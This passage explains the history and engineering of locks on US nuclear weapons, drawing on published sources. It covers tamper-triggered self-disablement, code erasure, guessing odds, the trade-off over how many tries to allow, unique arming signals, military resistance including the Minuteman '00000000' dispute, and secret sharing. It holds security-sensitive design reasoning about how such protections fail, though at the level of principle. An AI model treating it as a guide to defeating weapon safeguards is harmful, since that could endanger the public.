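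Scientists at Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California, had started on a different approach in 1961. They accepted that no lock could be indestructible, so they tried to build a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its lock. Wiesner's study for Kennedy recommended research on the same idea.

The Livermore scientists had many threats in mind, including, according to Taylor, an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic trying to fire one, the theft of a complete weapon, and a saboteur who wanted either to fire a weapon or to make it inert. The saboteur is the hardest case for a weapon that disables itself when attacked, because someone who only wants it out of action can simply attack it. Designers can make the self-disabling mechanism less sensitive to avoid this, but then a skilled thief can do more to the weapon before it disables itself. The scientists came up with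 the list themselves. Taylor complained that both laboratories were setting their own objectives, without guidance on how the locks should perform, which weapons they were for, when they were needed, or who would hold the codes.

Taylor expected the Livermore system to take several years to develop. Engineers could then build it into new weapons but not add it to old ones. It would also need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time, so better protection against theft would make the weapon more dependent on its links to headquarters.

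According to Stein and Feaver, the laboratories had shown by 1964 that the approach would work, but Stevens gives a less straightforward account. The Atomic Energy Commission moved the project from Livermore to Sandia in 1963, and engineers there found that they had no performance specification to design against because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. Sandia set up a group to attack the designs and hired the Stanford Research Institute and a young local firm to do the same. Sandia had finished development by about 1965, but no military program had asked for the technology. Sandia shelved it and disbanded the design team.

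Stein and Feaver report that the perfected system later went into weapons with Category D and F locks. Sandia designed the Category D lock for the Lance warhead, which was in the stockpile by 1973, so the technology may have been finished roughly eight years before it was used. The active protection described in today's handbook fits the description of the Livermore idea, but no released document connects the two.

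Anderson writes that a demolition charge is too small and simple for its lock to be hidden out of reach, so the military stores such weapons in containers that sense tampering. He calls the container a "prescribed action protective system", or PAPS. Stevens uses the same initials for the whole family of self-protecting systems, which he calls "permissive arming and protection", so "PAPS" in a document doesn't always mean a container.

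### The claim about a national laboratory

Stein and Feaver made the strongest public claim for these weapons in 1987, when they wrote that it was "currently believed" that even a national laboratory with the drawings could not detonate one without the code. They did not say who believed this, and the passage does not cite a test. A later book, *Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the same sentence but calls it an "assurance target", meaning a standard that designers were trying to meet. Because it repeats their claim, the later book adds no independent evidence.

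The mention of drawings shows how much the aim had changed since the first locks. In 1961 Stevens worried that the manuals given to military personnel were thorough enough to teach a bad actor how the weapons worked, and he recommended distributing them less widely. If the claim is true, a leaked manual matters much less, because the protection depends on the code and on what the weapon does under attack. Cryptographers likewise try to design systems that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about the design except the key.

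Sandia tested its designs by having engineers play the attacker, which it called "blackhatting". This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, but the released history does not give the results for the self-protecting systems. By Stevens's definition, blackhatting tested only the protective hardware, not the handling of codes, so even perfect results would show nothing about a thief who bribed someone for the code. The claim also concerns only the stolen weapon as it stands, and does not rule out that a laboratory of that quality could build another one from the nuclear material.

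According to Anderson, designers assume that a hostile government might steal a whole shipment and sacrifice some of the bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that works. This makes the standard even harder to meet. As an invented example, if the protection on each bomb had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a thief with ten bombs would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of defeating at least one. The protection on later bombs would probably be more likely to fail, because the thief would learn from each failed attempt.

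### Erasing the codes first

Anderson writes that the devices holding codes for firing and servicing weapons have defenses similar to those of the weapons themselves, and that destroying the code is always a priority. He gives few sources for these details, so they are weaker evidence than the official definitions.

Such a device keeps its code in electronic memory and monitors for tampering. When it detects an attack, it erases the memory and may then destroy its own electronics. The erasure has to finish before the attacker can disable the alarm. Anderson says this is why the "football", the command device that an aide carries near the president, is thick. Even a very fast attack has to travel through that thickness, which gives the alarm time to act.

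Physical destruction can also leave readable pieces behind. A control device on US airborne command posts was designed to blow itself up, but tests showed that chip fragments a millimeter across could survive. Programmers then changed the software to store the secret in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the chip, so that no fragment of that size would contain both.

Anderson does not explain how the two parts combine, but a standard method uses addition. If the secret is 7319, the device might pick a random number, such as 2846, store it in one place, and store the difference, 4473, in the other. If a sum goes above 9999, the device drops the extra digit. Someone who recovers only 2846 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 10,000 possible secrets could be produced by exactly one second number.

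Designers also try to limit what someone can learn from a single code, so that a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery does not learn the code that unlocks every bomb. One solution is to calculate each bomb's code from a master code using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Headquarters can then derive any bomb's code from the master code, but the technician cannot work out the master code from one bomb's code. Anderson states that US systems now use public-key cryptography for this purpose.

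Erasing a code and destroying a weapon's components protect different things. In the earlier invented example, twenty bombs at two bases all accept the code 880135. Suppose a thief steals one bomb and a device that holds the code. If the device erases the code but the bomb's own protection fails, the thief may get one working bomb. If the bomb destroys its own components but the code survives, that bomb is useless, but the stolen code will unlock the other nineteen until someone changes their code.

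Erasing the code by mistake also does less harm than destroying the bombs by mistake if headquarters has another copy of the code, because the bombs are undamaged. But erasing the code does not stop a thief who bypasses the lock, since the parts behind a PAL's switch work whether or not anyone still knows the code.

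## Calculating the risks of a limited number of tries

A limit on tries makes a code harder to guess, but a run of wrong entries can leave the authorized crew unable to use the weapon. The risks of a correct guess and of a lockout both depend on how many tries the lock allows. That number is not public for any US weapon, so we assume it is five.

### The odds of guessing a code

Take a lock with N possible codes, of which m are valid. Someone who knows nothing about the codes has an m in N chance on the first guess. They would not repeat a code that had failed, so each further guess adds roughly the same chance. After t tries:

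chance of guessing a valid code ≈ t × m / N

The result is exact for a single valid code, and a very close approximation for several codes as long as t × m is far smaller than N.

| Codes in the lock | N | m | Chance in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-digit code | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Six 6-digit codes | 1 million | 6 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Six 12-digit codes | 1 trillion | 6 | 3 in 100 billion |

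These are the code lengths reported for successive generations of PAL, though the 12-digit code is uncertain. Storing six codes makes it six times easier to guess one of them, but adding two digits makes each code a hundred times harder to guess. Guessing any one of six 6-digit codes is therefore about 17 times as hard as guessing a single 4-digit code.

Without a limit, the thief can keep trying codes until one works. At ten seconds a try, a person could enter all 10,000 4-digit codes in about 28 hours. If any of six codes would open the lock, finding one would take about 17 days on average with 6-digit codes and about 45,000 years with 12-digit codes. But a machine that made a million tries a second could try all trillion 12-digit codes in less than 12 days, so even a 12-digit lock needs a limit if it accepts codes that fast.

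According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the weapons laboratories found that people could not use passwords of more than twelve digits in battlefield conditions. Engineers therefore could not keep adding digits to make codes harder to guess, and limiting the number of tries makes up for the shorter codes.

The formula also assumes that someone picked the codes at random. If officers chose dates because they were easy to remember, a century contains only 36,525 of them. A thief who suspected this would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance against six such codes, instead of 3 in 100,000.

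A thief with 100 weapons that share six 6-digit codes gets 500 tries instead of five, because when one weapon locks, they can try new codes on the next. Their chance of finding a code rises to 3 in 1,000. If the weapons shared a single 4-digit code, it would rise to 1 in 20.

If every weapon had a different code, the thief would still have 500 tries and almost the same chance of opening at least one. But each code they guessed would open only one weapon, whereas a shared code would open every weapon that had not yet locked, about fifty on average. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a compromise in which only a small batch of warheads shares a code.

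### Locking out the rightful crew

Suppose a crew gets 2% of its entries wrong and the errors are independent. The chance of five wrong entries in a row is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, so on these figures the risk of accidental lockout is negligible.

But wrong entries can have a shared cause. If one code sheet in 1,000 has a wrong digit, a careful crew will type the same wrong code five times. Lockout then happens about once in 1,000 occasions, roughly 300,000 times as often as independent slips would cause it. If a whole base used the same bad sheet, all its bombs could lock on the same day. Allowing ten tries would make lockouts from independent slips rarer but would not prevent those caused by a bad sheet. Having the crew stop after two failures and check the code with headquarters would help more, provided they could make contact.

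If five people each independently miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. Yet *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts how five layers of checking failed in 2007, when US Air Force crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane. Ground crew did not wait for an inspection to finish, nobody at the control center checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and people tend to check less carefully when they expect others to check too.

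Hardware can have the same weakness. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper 2002), a Sandia report, describes a proposed system that would forward an arming signal only after passing 429 software tests. Its designers put the chance of passing them all by accident at less than 1 in 10¹²⁹. But every test recorded its result in the same single bit of memory, so if that bit stuck in one position, the system would pass all 429. Cooper quotes another engineer's advice that such tiny numbers mean only that the system will fail in some way nobody considered.

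These odds don't apply to someone who wants to trigger the lockout. They don't need to know the codes, and at ten seconds a try, five wrong entries take less than a minute. Lockout is certain unless one of the entries happens to be valid. Raising the limit to fifty would delay a saboteur by only a few minutes. Protection therefore depends on keeping such people away from the keypad, and US rules forbid anyone below the president from approaching a nuclear weapon alone.

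For a bomb in a guarded shelter, the try limit adds little to this danger, since a saboteur who can reach the keypad could probably damage the bomb in other ways. It adds much more if people can enter codes remotely, because an attacker could then disable the device without going near it.

### Choosing the number of tries

Elliott describes every safeguard on a nuclear weapon as a trade between usability and security. For a try limit, the trade can be written as a sum of two expected harms, one from misuse and one from denial:

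expected harm = a × (t × m / N) × M + [n × (pᵗ + c) + h] × D

The new symbols stand for these quantities over the life of one weapon:

- a is the chance that a thief gets the weapon and tries to guess a code.
- M is the harm if the thief succeeds.
- n is the number of occasions on which the crew enters a code.
- p is the chance of an independent slip in one entry.
- c is the chance, on each occasion, of a shared error such as a bad code sheet.
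- h is the chance that someone forces a lockout on purpose.
- D is the harm from one lockout.

Each extra try allowed adds the same amount to the harm from guessing, but it divides the harm from independent slips by 1/p, where p is the chance that a crew slips on any one try. If crews slip 2% of the time, each extra try divides that harm by fifty.

As an invented example, let the weapon have six 6-digit codes, a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft and 100 occasions for entering a code. Put the harm from misuse at $1 trillion. A permanent lockout costs $1 million because the weapon must go back to the plant, while a lockout that a technician can reset at the base costs $10,000. Leaving out shared errors and sabotage, the expected harm is:

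| Tries allowed | From guessing | From slips, permanent lockout | Total, permanent | Total, resettable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,006,000 | $26,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 | $12,400 |
| 3 | $18,000 | $800 | $18,800 | $18,008 |
| 4 | $24,000 | $16 | $24,016 | $24,000 |
| 5 | $30,000 | Less than $1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The best limit is three tries if lockout is permanent and two if a technician can reset it. Permanent lockout is a hundred times as bad in this calculation, but it raises the best limit by only one try, so a worse lockout justifies more tries, but not many more.

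Shared errors, such as a bad code sheet, matter more than the number of tries allowed. If one code sheet in 1,000 is bad, these errors add $100,000 to the expected harm if lockout is permanent and $1,000 if the lock can be reset, regardless of the number of tries. The resettable lock therefore seems much better.

But a thief who could reset the lock could keep guessing until a code worked. In this example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft and $1 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $1 billion times the chance that the thief can reset the lock. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000, which cancels the saving. A permanent lock on a nuclear weapon is therefore reasonable unless thieves would have almost no chance of resetting a resettable one. If misuse would cause only $1 billion of harm, the resettable lock would be better until the thief's chance of resetting it reached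 about 1 in 10.

Nobody knows the true values of a and M, and Stevens doubted that anyone could meaningfully calculate the risk of misuse. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

### One try or many in the arming signal

Sandia also had to choose whether to allow one try or many for the stronglink, the safety switch that guards against accidents. The stronglink's arming signal does not need to be secret, so Sandia has published far more of its reasoning about stronglinks than about PALs.

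A bomb that falls from a plane by accident goes through essentially the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so sensors that detect a fall cannot distinguish between them. Engineers therefore added a signal that shows human intent and that an accident is very unlikely to imitate (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) compares the signal to a route through a maze with a two-way choice at every step. In designs that allow one try, the signal has 24 bits, one for each step, and one wrong turn locks the switch. If a damaged circuit generated each bit at random, like a fair coin toss, its chance of producing the right signal would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 16.8 million.

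However, signals from damaged circuits are not as random as fair coin flips. If the correct route were 23 left turns followed by one right turn, a circuit that produced an average of 23 lefts for every right would have about a 1 in 64 chance of following it. Sandia therefore uses equal numbers of lefts and rights, so that any bias toward one makes the correct signal less likely. A signal that alternates between left and right is also balanced, but a live wire swinging between two others could produce it. Designers therefore also balance the pairs of neighboring choices and reject signals with other regular patterns.

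For the 24-step signals now in use, Cooper calculates that the chance of an accidental match is between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 40,000, depending on how strongly each step may depend on earlier ones. This leaves a wide margin, because each of a weapon's two safety subsystems is allowed to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. Those two limits multiply to one in a million only if the subsystems are independent. Another Sandia report, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, calls estimates of the chance of an accidental match deceptive, because that chance depends on what else is travelling along the same channel.

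Some delivery systems needed a way to reverse arming after a crew had committed to it, so Sandia also made a switch that could reset and try again. A fault that kept sending signals could then make many tries. Spray and Cooper multiply the chance per try by the number of tries, and they assume a fault might last 30 days before anyone corrected it. At one try every 20 milliseconds, a rate Cooper uses for a related electronic circuit, that is about 130 million tries. A 24-step signal with a 1 in 8 million chance per try would almost certainly occur at least once. Against random signals, each extra step halves the chance, so offsetting 130 million tries would take 27 more steps.

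The actual resettable switch, the MC2969, is mechanical and slower. Its signal has 47 steps, but the sequence is poorly balanced, so it gives less protection than a balanced signal of the same length. Cooper reports that Curt Mueller, a colleague at Sandia, calculated in the late 1980s that a balanced signal of 28 steps would protect as well against a source in which each step depends on the one before. Spray and Cooper conclude that a resettable design can only delay accidental arming, whereas a one-try design can prevent it. The modern signals that Cooper describes have 24 steps and go to switches with no electrical reset.

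Sandia also considered how a crew should enter the signal. On some control consoles, the operator typed the 47-step signal on a keyboard as eight characters, each giving the length of a run of identical steps. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, compared with 141 trillion for 47 separate steps. One analysis put the chance of an accidental match at about 1 in 4 billion, assuming that every key was equally likely each time. Cooper got about 1 in 270 by assuming instead that only the seven keys in the code mattered and that one keystroke made certain others more likely. Cooper does not consider that figure reliable either, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

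In another design, an operator typed five digits, and software turned them into two 24-step signals. The software used only whether each digit was odd or even, so 3,125 of the 100,000 possible entries would have worked. In the guessing formula, m was therefore 3,125, though the designers presumably thought it was 1.

An operator could avoid these problems by pressing one of two keys for each step, but people would make too many mistakes in 24 keystrokes. Spray and Cooper therefore judged keyboards unsuitable. They recommended storing the whole signal on a separate part, such as a memory key or a bar code, and having the operator put it into a reader only when the weapon is needed.

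A transmission error could lock a one-try switch and prevent authorized use. In one weapon design, a buffer, or temporary memory, holds the signal until the bomb has left the aircraft. The crew can check the stored signal and resend it if it is wrong, without using up the switch's only try. But if the system can report whether a stored signal is correct, a fault could keep changing the signal until the system reported a match. Spray and Cooper suggest storing the information for this check in the separate part, so that the system cannot recognize a correct signal until the operator inserts that part. A code lock would have the same weakness if it checked a code without counting the attempt.

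### Keys too long to guess

Computers can use keys that are too long for a crew to type in battle. A 128-bit key, a common length for encryption, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker with a billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. The chance of finding the right key within a century would be about 1 in 100 million. A limit on tries is therefore not needed to prevent guessing, provided that the key is random and the encryption has no flaw that offers a shortcut.

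The owner of encrypted model weights could not enforce a limit on tries against a thief. The thief could copy the files and test keys on their own machines, where nothing would count the failures.

Try limits matter again if something short unlocks the long key. Suppose a chip releases a 128-bit key to anyone who enters the right 6-digit passcode. A thief with the chip would guess the passcode instead of the key, and would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success in five tries.

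A secret that is hard to guess can still fail once an attacker has seen it in use. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example in which a three-digit number carries one of two attack orders. The number is genuine if dividing it by 337 leaves a secret remainder, and whether it is odd or even determines the target. An enemy who has seen no messages has about a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order, but one who has seen a message and knows what it means can always change the target by adding or subtracting 337. Well-designed digital signatures prevent this kind of change, but designers have to build in that protection because a longer key does not provide it.

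A try limit still has two uses when the key is long and random. First, several failures in a row suggest a fault or an intruder, because an approved machine should almost never present a wrong key. An alert is enough here, since a lockout would let the intruder shut out the owner without making the key any harder to guess. Second, a limit can protect the people who approve an AI system's actions, because someone who faces the same request repeatedly may approve it by mistake.

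## How the locks worked out in military service

The officers who would have had to fight with nuclear weapons worried more about being unable to use a locked weapon than about someone guessing its code. Their objections help explain why installing the locks took more than thirty years.

### The military's case

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wrote that arrangements for custody and control of nuclear weapons were satisfactory and needed no changes. According to a summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the chiefs' paper showed that they were suspicious of anything that might bypass the chain of command. John Pender, who read it for the State Department, came away feeling that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit in a conflict, without waiting for the president.

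By September 1962, three months after Kennedy ordered the locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted that the locks had some use. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the devices could serve a purpose in certain areas, mainly where other nationals might misuse a US weapon. But he warned that a device hurried into service could leave US forces "disarmed, in effect". He said communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to hold weapons "only to find them inoperative" because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

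Chet Holifield, who chaired the session, shared this worry even though he had pushed for the locks. On its tour of NATO sites, the committee had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

Wiesner's study for the White House had already addressed the risks of faulty locks and late codes. If the unlocking number is sent in the same message as the order to fire, the lock adds little risk that a crew will be unable to carry out the order, because a crew that misses the message doesn't receive the order either.

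The loss of a headquarters is a harder problem, because it can leave commanders with permission to fire but no code. According to *MAD FICTION* (Blair, 2014), successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. A general who used that authority after an attack on Washington would also have needed any codes the weapons required.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, was a harsh critic of the Air Force, but his account supports this part of its case. He describes declassified studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill or cut off US leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. The Air Force kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock as a backup. Blair served in the plane's unit in the early 1970s and recalls that nobody had much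 confidence that the plane would survive or that its radios would reach the forces.

### What the officers gained

The argument that locks would let them spread their weapons out eventually won over many officers. An enemy can quickly destroy or capture a few large depots. Many small sites are harder to attack, but before the locks, each one was another place where someone might seize a usable weapon.

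President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, did not resume shipments of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Commanders who wanted more weapons near the front therefore had a reason to accept the locks.

Suppose an army keeps 100 weapons in two depots. An enemy could destroy them all with two strikes. If the army spreads the weapons evenly over twenty sites, two strikes destroy only ten. But the army can't use the remaining ninety unless it can get a code to the other eighteen sites. Dispersal protected weapons against attack but made them depend more on communications, which Lemnitzer had worried about.

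### A slow installation

Kennedy's program was almost certainly not complete by September 1962, the date given in some popular accounts, such as Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020). Congress was still considering the funding request that month, and Wiesner had estimated that even the smallest version of the program would take until June 1963.

In March 1963 the White House gave the program the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). In July 1964, a month before the planned completion date, the Pentagon was still sending the White House modified schedules. These were attached to the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964). Censors removed parts of them before release, so the length of the delay is unclear.

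Ten years later, in 1974, many of the short-range US weapons in the field still lacked PALs, according to *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned this while two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were in an armed quarrel. He also learned that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of those weapons. Installing the missing locks took about two more years.

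Stein and Feaver describe less progress, reporting that about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks in 1981. Some later accounts apply this figure to the whole US arsenal, probably by mistake.

The sources seem to conflict partly because they count different things. If a combination lock counts as a PAL, the military could have finished fitting PALs in 1976 and still had mechanical locks on half its European weapons in 1981. If only coded switches count, artillery shells with combination locks may make up part of the third of overseas weapons that had no PAL in 1990. These differences cannot explain the claim that the last mechanical locks were gone by 1987, because the official 1990 handbook lists shells that still had them.

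Even weapons that had locks were not always locked. Blair writes that bombs for US strategic bombers had active PALs in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they "zeroed out" these locks, apparently leaving them open, and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. This fits War on the Rocks' description of PALs as protection for weapons in transit and storage. The practice also left the bombs most ready for use with one less barrier against someone who removed them from the aircraft.

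### The Navy's exemption

Kennedy's order covered bombs for Navy attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Holifield's committee objected that locking weapons on Navy ships might cause delay for no benefit, since those weapons were already completely in American hands. Lemnitzer agreed that the government should be wary of locking them.

The Navy largely succeeded in keeping PALs off its weapons at sea for decades, although some, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks for use ashore. Locks were less useful at sea because thieves could not easily reach a ship and no foreign troops had custody of the weapons. A submerged submarine also might not receive the code. Submarine launches instead required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew, so a captain could not easily act alone.

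This arrangement did not protect against a false order that the whole crew believed. Blair reports that in the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found a weakness in the network that carried launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic, which could have let hackers take control of a transmitter. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that came without warning. The Air Force did not make the same change for Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack could have destroyed their missiles while they waited. Submarines could wait because an enemy would have trouble finding them.

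Around 1996 or 1997, the Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines. Some accounts describe it as a PAL on every weapon, others as a control on the submarine's launch system. In the second version, a key needed for launch is kept in a safe, and the crew receives the combination only with the launch order. This version is more specific and fits the Navy's earlier practice better, but the details lack official confirmation.

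### The eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order for NATO did not cover Minuteman missiles, because they stood in silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locking them until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, set all the missile locks to 00000000. Crews had a checklist that required them to confirm that no digit other than zero had been dialed in. According to Blair, the command worried more about locks interfering with a wartime launch order than about an unauthorized launch. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally arranged for the locks. He told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".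 Blair dates the first real use of the locks to 1977.

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Pentagon's reply that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Enabling a missile lets it accept a launch command, which crews give separately. Blair (2015) quotes the same denial as "enable or launch", so the exact wording is uncertain.

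In his rebuttal, Blair quoted the Air Force's technical manuals. The 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of eight dials on the panel that enabled the missiles, and a picture shows them set that way. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch beside the dials but none for entering a code. By March 1978, the manual included a step for entering a code.

According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty, so it needed equipment to prevent the other from launching alone. It planned to remove the enabling code from the control center and install a panel that needed a code from outside, which would arrive in the launch order.

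Both sides could be right if the zeros were only a dial setting rather than the code itself. The 1973 manual states that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, and the official history describes the code as present in the control center. The equipment may therefore have stored a different code and released it when the dials were set to zero. Blair rejected this reading, insisting that the zeros were the code and that the missiles would not accept a launch command without them. The passages he quotes do not settle the question.

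The denial also does not contradict Blair's more important claim, that the dials stood at zero and that crews before 1977 could enable their missiles without a code from outside. The command's own history supports him, because it describes eliminating the control center's "independent launch capability" as a requirement for the new equipment. Blair complains that the Air Force showed Congress a picture of the new panel as if crews had used it throughout the 1970s.

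Blair's evidence does not show that one person could easily start a war. Launching normally took two crews in separate control centers. A single crew's command would take effect only after at least thirty minutes, and any other surviving crew in the squadron could veto it. The quoted manuals also do not give a reason for the zeros, so the explanation of the motive comes from Blair. Commonplace Facts quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who agreed with Blair that the Air Force had generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make weapons harder to use.

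The command accepted a real code when it stood to gain from one, much as officers in Europe had accepted locks in return for dispersal. The new panel compensated for relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other. The relaxed rule allowed crew members to nap, so the Air Force could operate with fewer crews.

Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. To change the codes, airmen have to visit the launch sites, where the process can take up to 20 hours, a maintenance team member explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. They also need extra guards, while the launch crews stay on alert.

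### When the wrong code goes in

The most specific public account of a lock failing its rightful users comes from bill (1998), in *pals*, a message to an online cryptography forum. The writer was apparently a former Sandia employee, but signed with only a first name and named no employer. According to the message, technicians occasionally loaded new codes other than the ones they had intended, and the weapons then had to go back to the Pantex plant for disassembly.

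The writer blamed an unreliable memory in a device called the T1563, apparently part of the recoding equipment, and bugs in about 112,000 lines of software. A colleague had asked the writer to review the software, but the writer had only heard about the memory problem secondhand.

This kind of fault can cause a lockout even when the crew makes no mistakes. Suppose technicians mean to store 415022 but the equipment stores 415027. Headquarters later sends 415022, the crew enters it correctly, and the weapon rejects it. Each time the crew tries again, the weapon gets closer to lockout. Technicians can catch the error by testing the code as soon as they load it, and open sources describe such a check for Category B locks. But if nobody knows which code the equipment stored, the check only shows that the weapon is unusable.

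The message is plausible, since Sandia admitted in 1990 that much of the recoding equipment was past its intended life, and a lock buried deep inside a weapon could well need factory work. But it is one person's unconfirmed recollection and gives no dates, weapon types or number of weapons affected. It shows at most that miscoding happened, not whether it was a rare nuisance or a serious drain on the stockpile.

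The government has not published figures on how many weapons locked after wrong entries, how many received the wrong codes, or how often crews entered codes at all. Blair cites a released list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list combines equipment failures, security lapses and safety violations, and Blair does not give a separate count for locks.

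Actual use provides no better evidence. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so it has never had to get unlocking codes to its troops during a nuclear attack. No thief is publicly known to have tried to get past a PAL on a stolen weapon. It is reassuring that no weapon has exploded without authorization, but guards, procedures and luck could explain that just as well as the locks could.

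### Who should hold the codes

Giving a code to more people makes it more likely that one of them survives to use it. Giving it to the American custodian of each weapon, as Wiesner's study allowed, would remove almost all the added risk that the lock would prevent authorized use, but it would also remove much of the protection against a disloyal custodian. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who became a senior Pentagon official, said in 1987 that sharing codes too widely could compromise control, while codes kept in too few places might not survive an attack.

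Open sources suggest a compromise in which PAL codes are fairly widely available in the chain of command, but not to the people in charge of individual weapons. Some air bases reportedly keep codes on hand in encrypted form.

Blair gives two examples of the risks of wider access. Christopher Cooke, the deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew, passed launch codes and attack options to the Soviet Union. The rest of the nuclear force used the same ones. Blair also told Burr that two Minuteman crew members could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. In both cases the secrets concerned orders rather than PALs, but a widely held unlocking code would carry the same risk.

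Secret sharing splits a code among several people so that none of them has the whole. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson links its development to fears in the late 1970s that a Soviet strike could kill the US leadership and leave the weapons intact but useless. A backup system would let certain combinations of officials or field commanders arm weapons together in a time of tension.

Suppose three officers should be able to recover the code 4150, but only if at least two of them cooperate. A computer picks a secret random number, here 2300. It adds this number to the code once for the first officer, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives 6450, 8750 and 11,050. The computer subtracts 10,007 from any result above 10,006, so the third officer gets 1043.

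The first two officers can subtract 6450 from 8750 to find the random number, 2300, then subtract that from 6450 to get 4150. Similar arithmetic works for the other pairs. One officer alone learns nothing, as with the secret split between two parts of a chip. If an attack kills any one of the three, the other two can still unlock the weapon.

The quorum, or number of people who must cooperate, sets the balance between denial and misuse. In the next example, five headquarters each hold one share. Each has a 20% chance of being out of action in a war and a 1% chance of being willing to misuse its share, all independently.

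| Who can unlock the weapons | Chance that too few headquarters survive | Chance that enough would misuse their shares |
|---|---|---|
| A single headquarters, with no backup | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| All five together | 67% | 1 in 10 billion |

With a quorum of two of the five headquarters, the weapons are less likely to be misused, and less likely to stay locked during a war, than with a single headquarters. Requiring all five makes misuse almost impossible but would probably leave the weapons locked during a war.

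In practice, an enemy would try to destroy all the headquarters at once, so they would not fail independently. The surviving headquarters would also have to reach each other or the weapon while communications were failing. Once officers combine their shares, whoever sees the result knows the whole code. To take back control after a crisis, the military would have to change the codes, which the Code Management System has made easier.

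### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Sharing a code among trusted officers does not help an owner who distrusts the maker of the lock. Possessing weapons can also mean little when someone else controls the codes. In the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons.

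After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan because they feared terrorists might steal its weapons. They decided that the law did not allow it, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help with other countries' nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials also objected that the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their arsenal. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent about $100 million on a secret program of training and equipment, including helicopters, night-vision devices and nuclear detectors.

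There is no public evidence that the United States planned such a switch, but Pakistan would have had trouble ruling one out. Some American locks accept several codes, and at least some US weapons have a code for disablement, so a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether a lock held an undisclosed code. The buyer could not find it by trying codes at random, because a limited-try lock would shut after a few attempts. Taking the lock apart would reveal more, but a tamper-resistant design is also hard for its owner to inspect. Buyers of AI chips have since raised a similar fear.

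One way around the problem is to share advice but no hardware. In the 1970s French scientists described their work on locks to American scientists, who told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" got around the legal limits on helping another country's weapons program, and it left France with locks its own engineers had designed. Pakistan reportedly developed its own version of the PAL too. That removed the fear of an American switch, but Americans who worried about theft had to take the quality of the locks largely on trust.

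## Tests and incidents with civilian lockout and erasure

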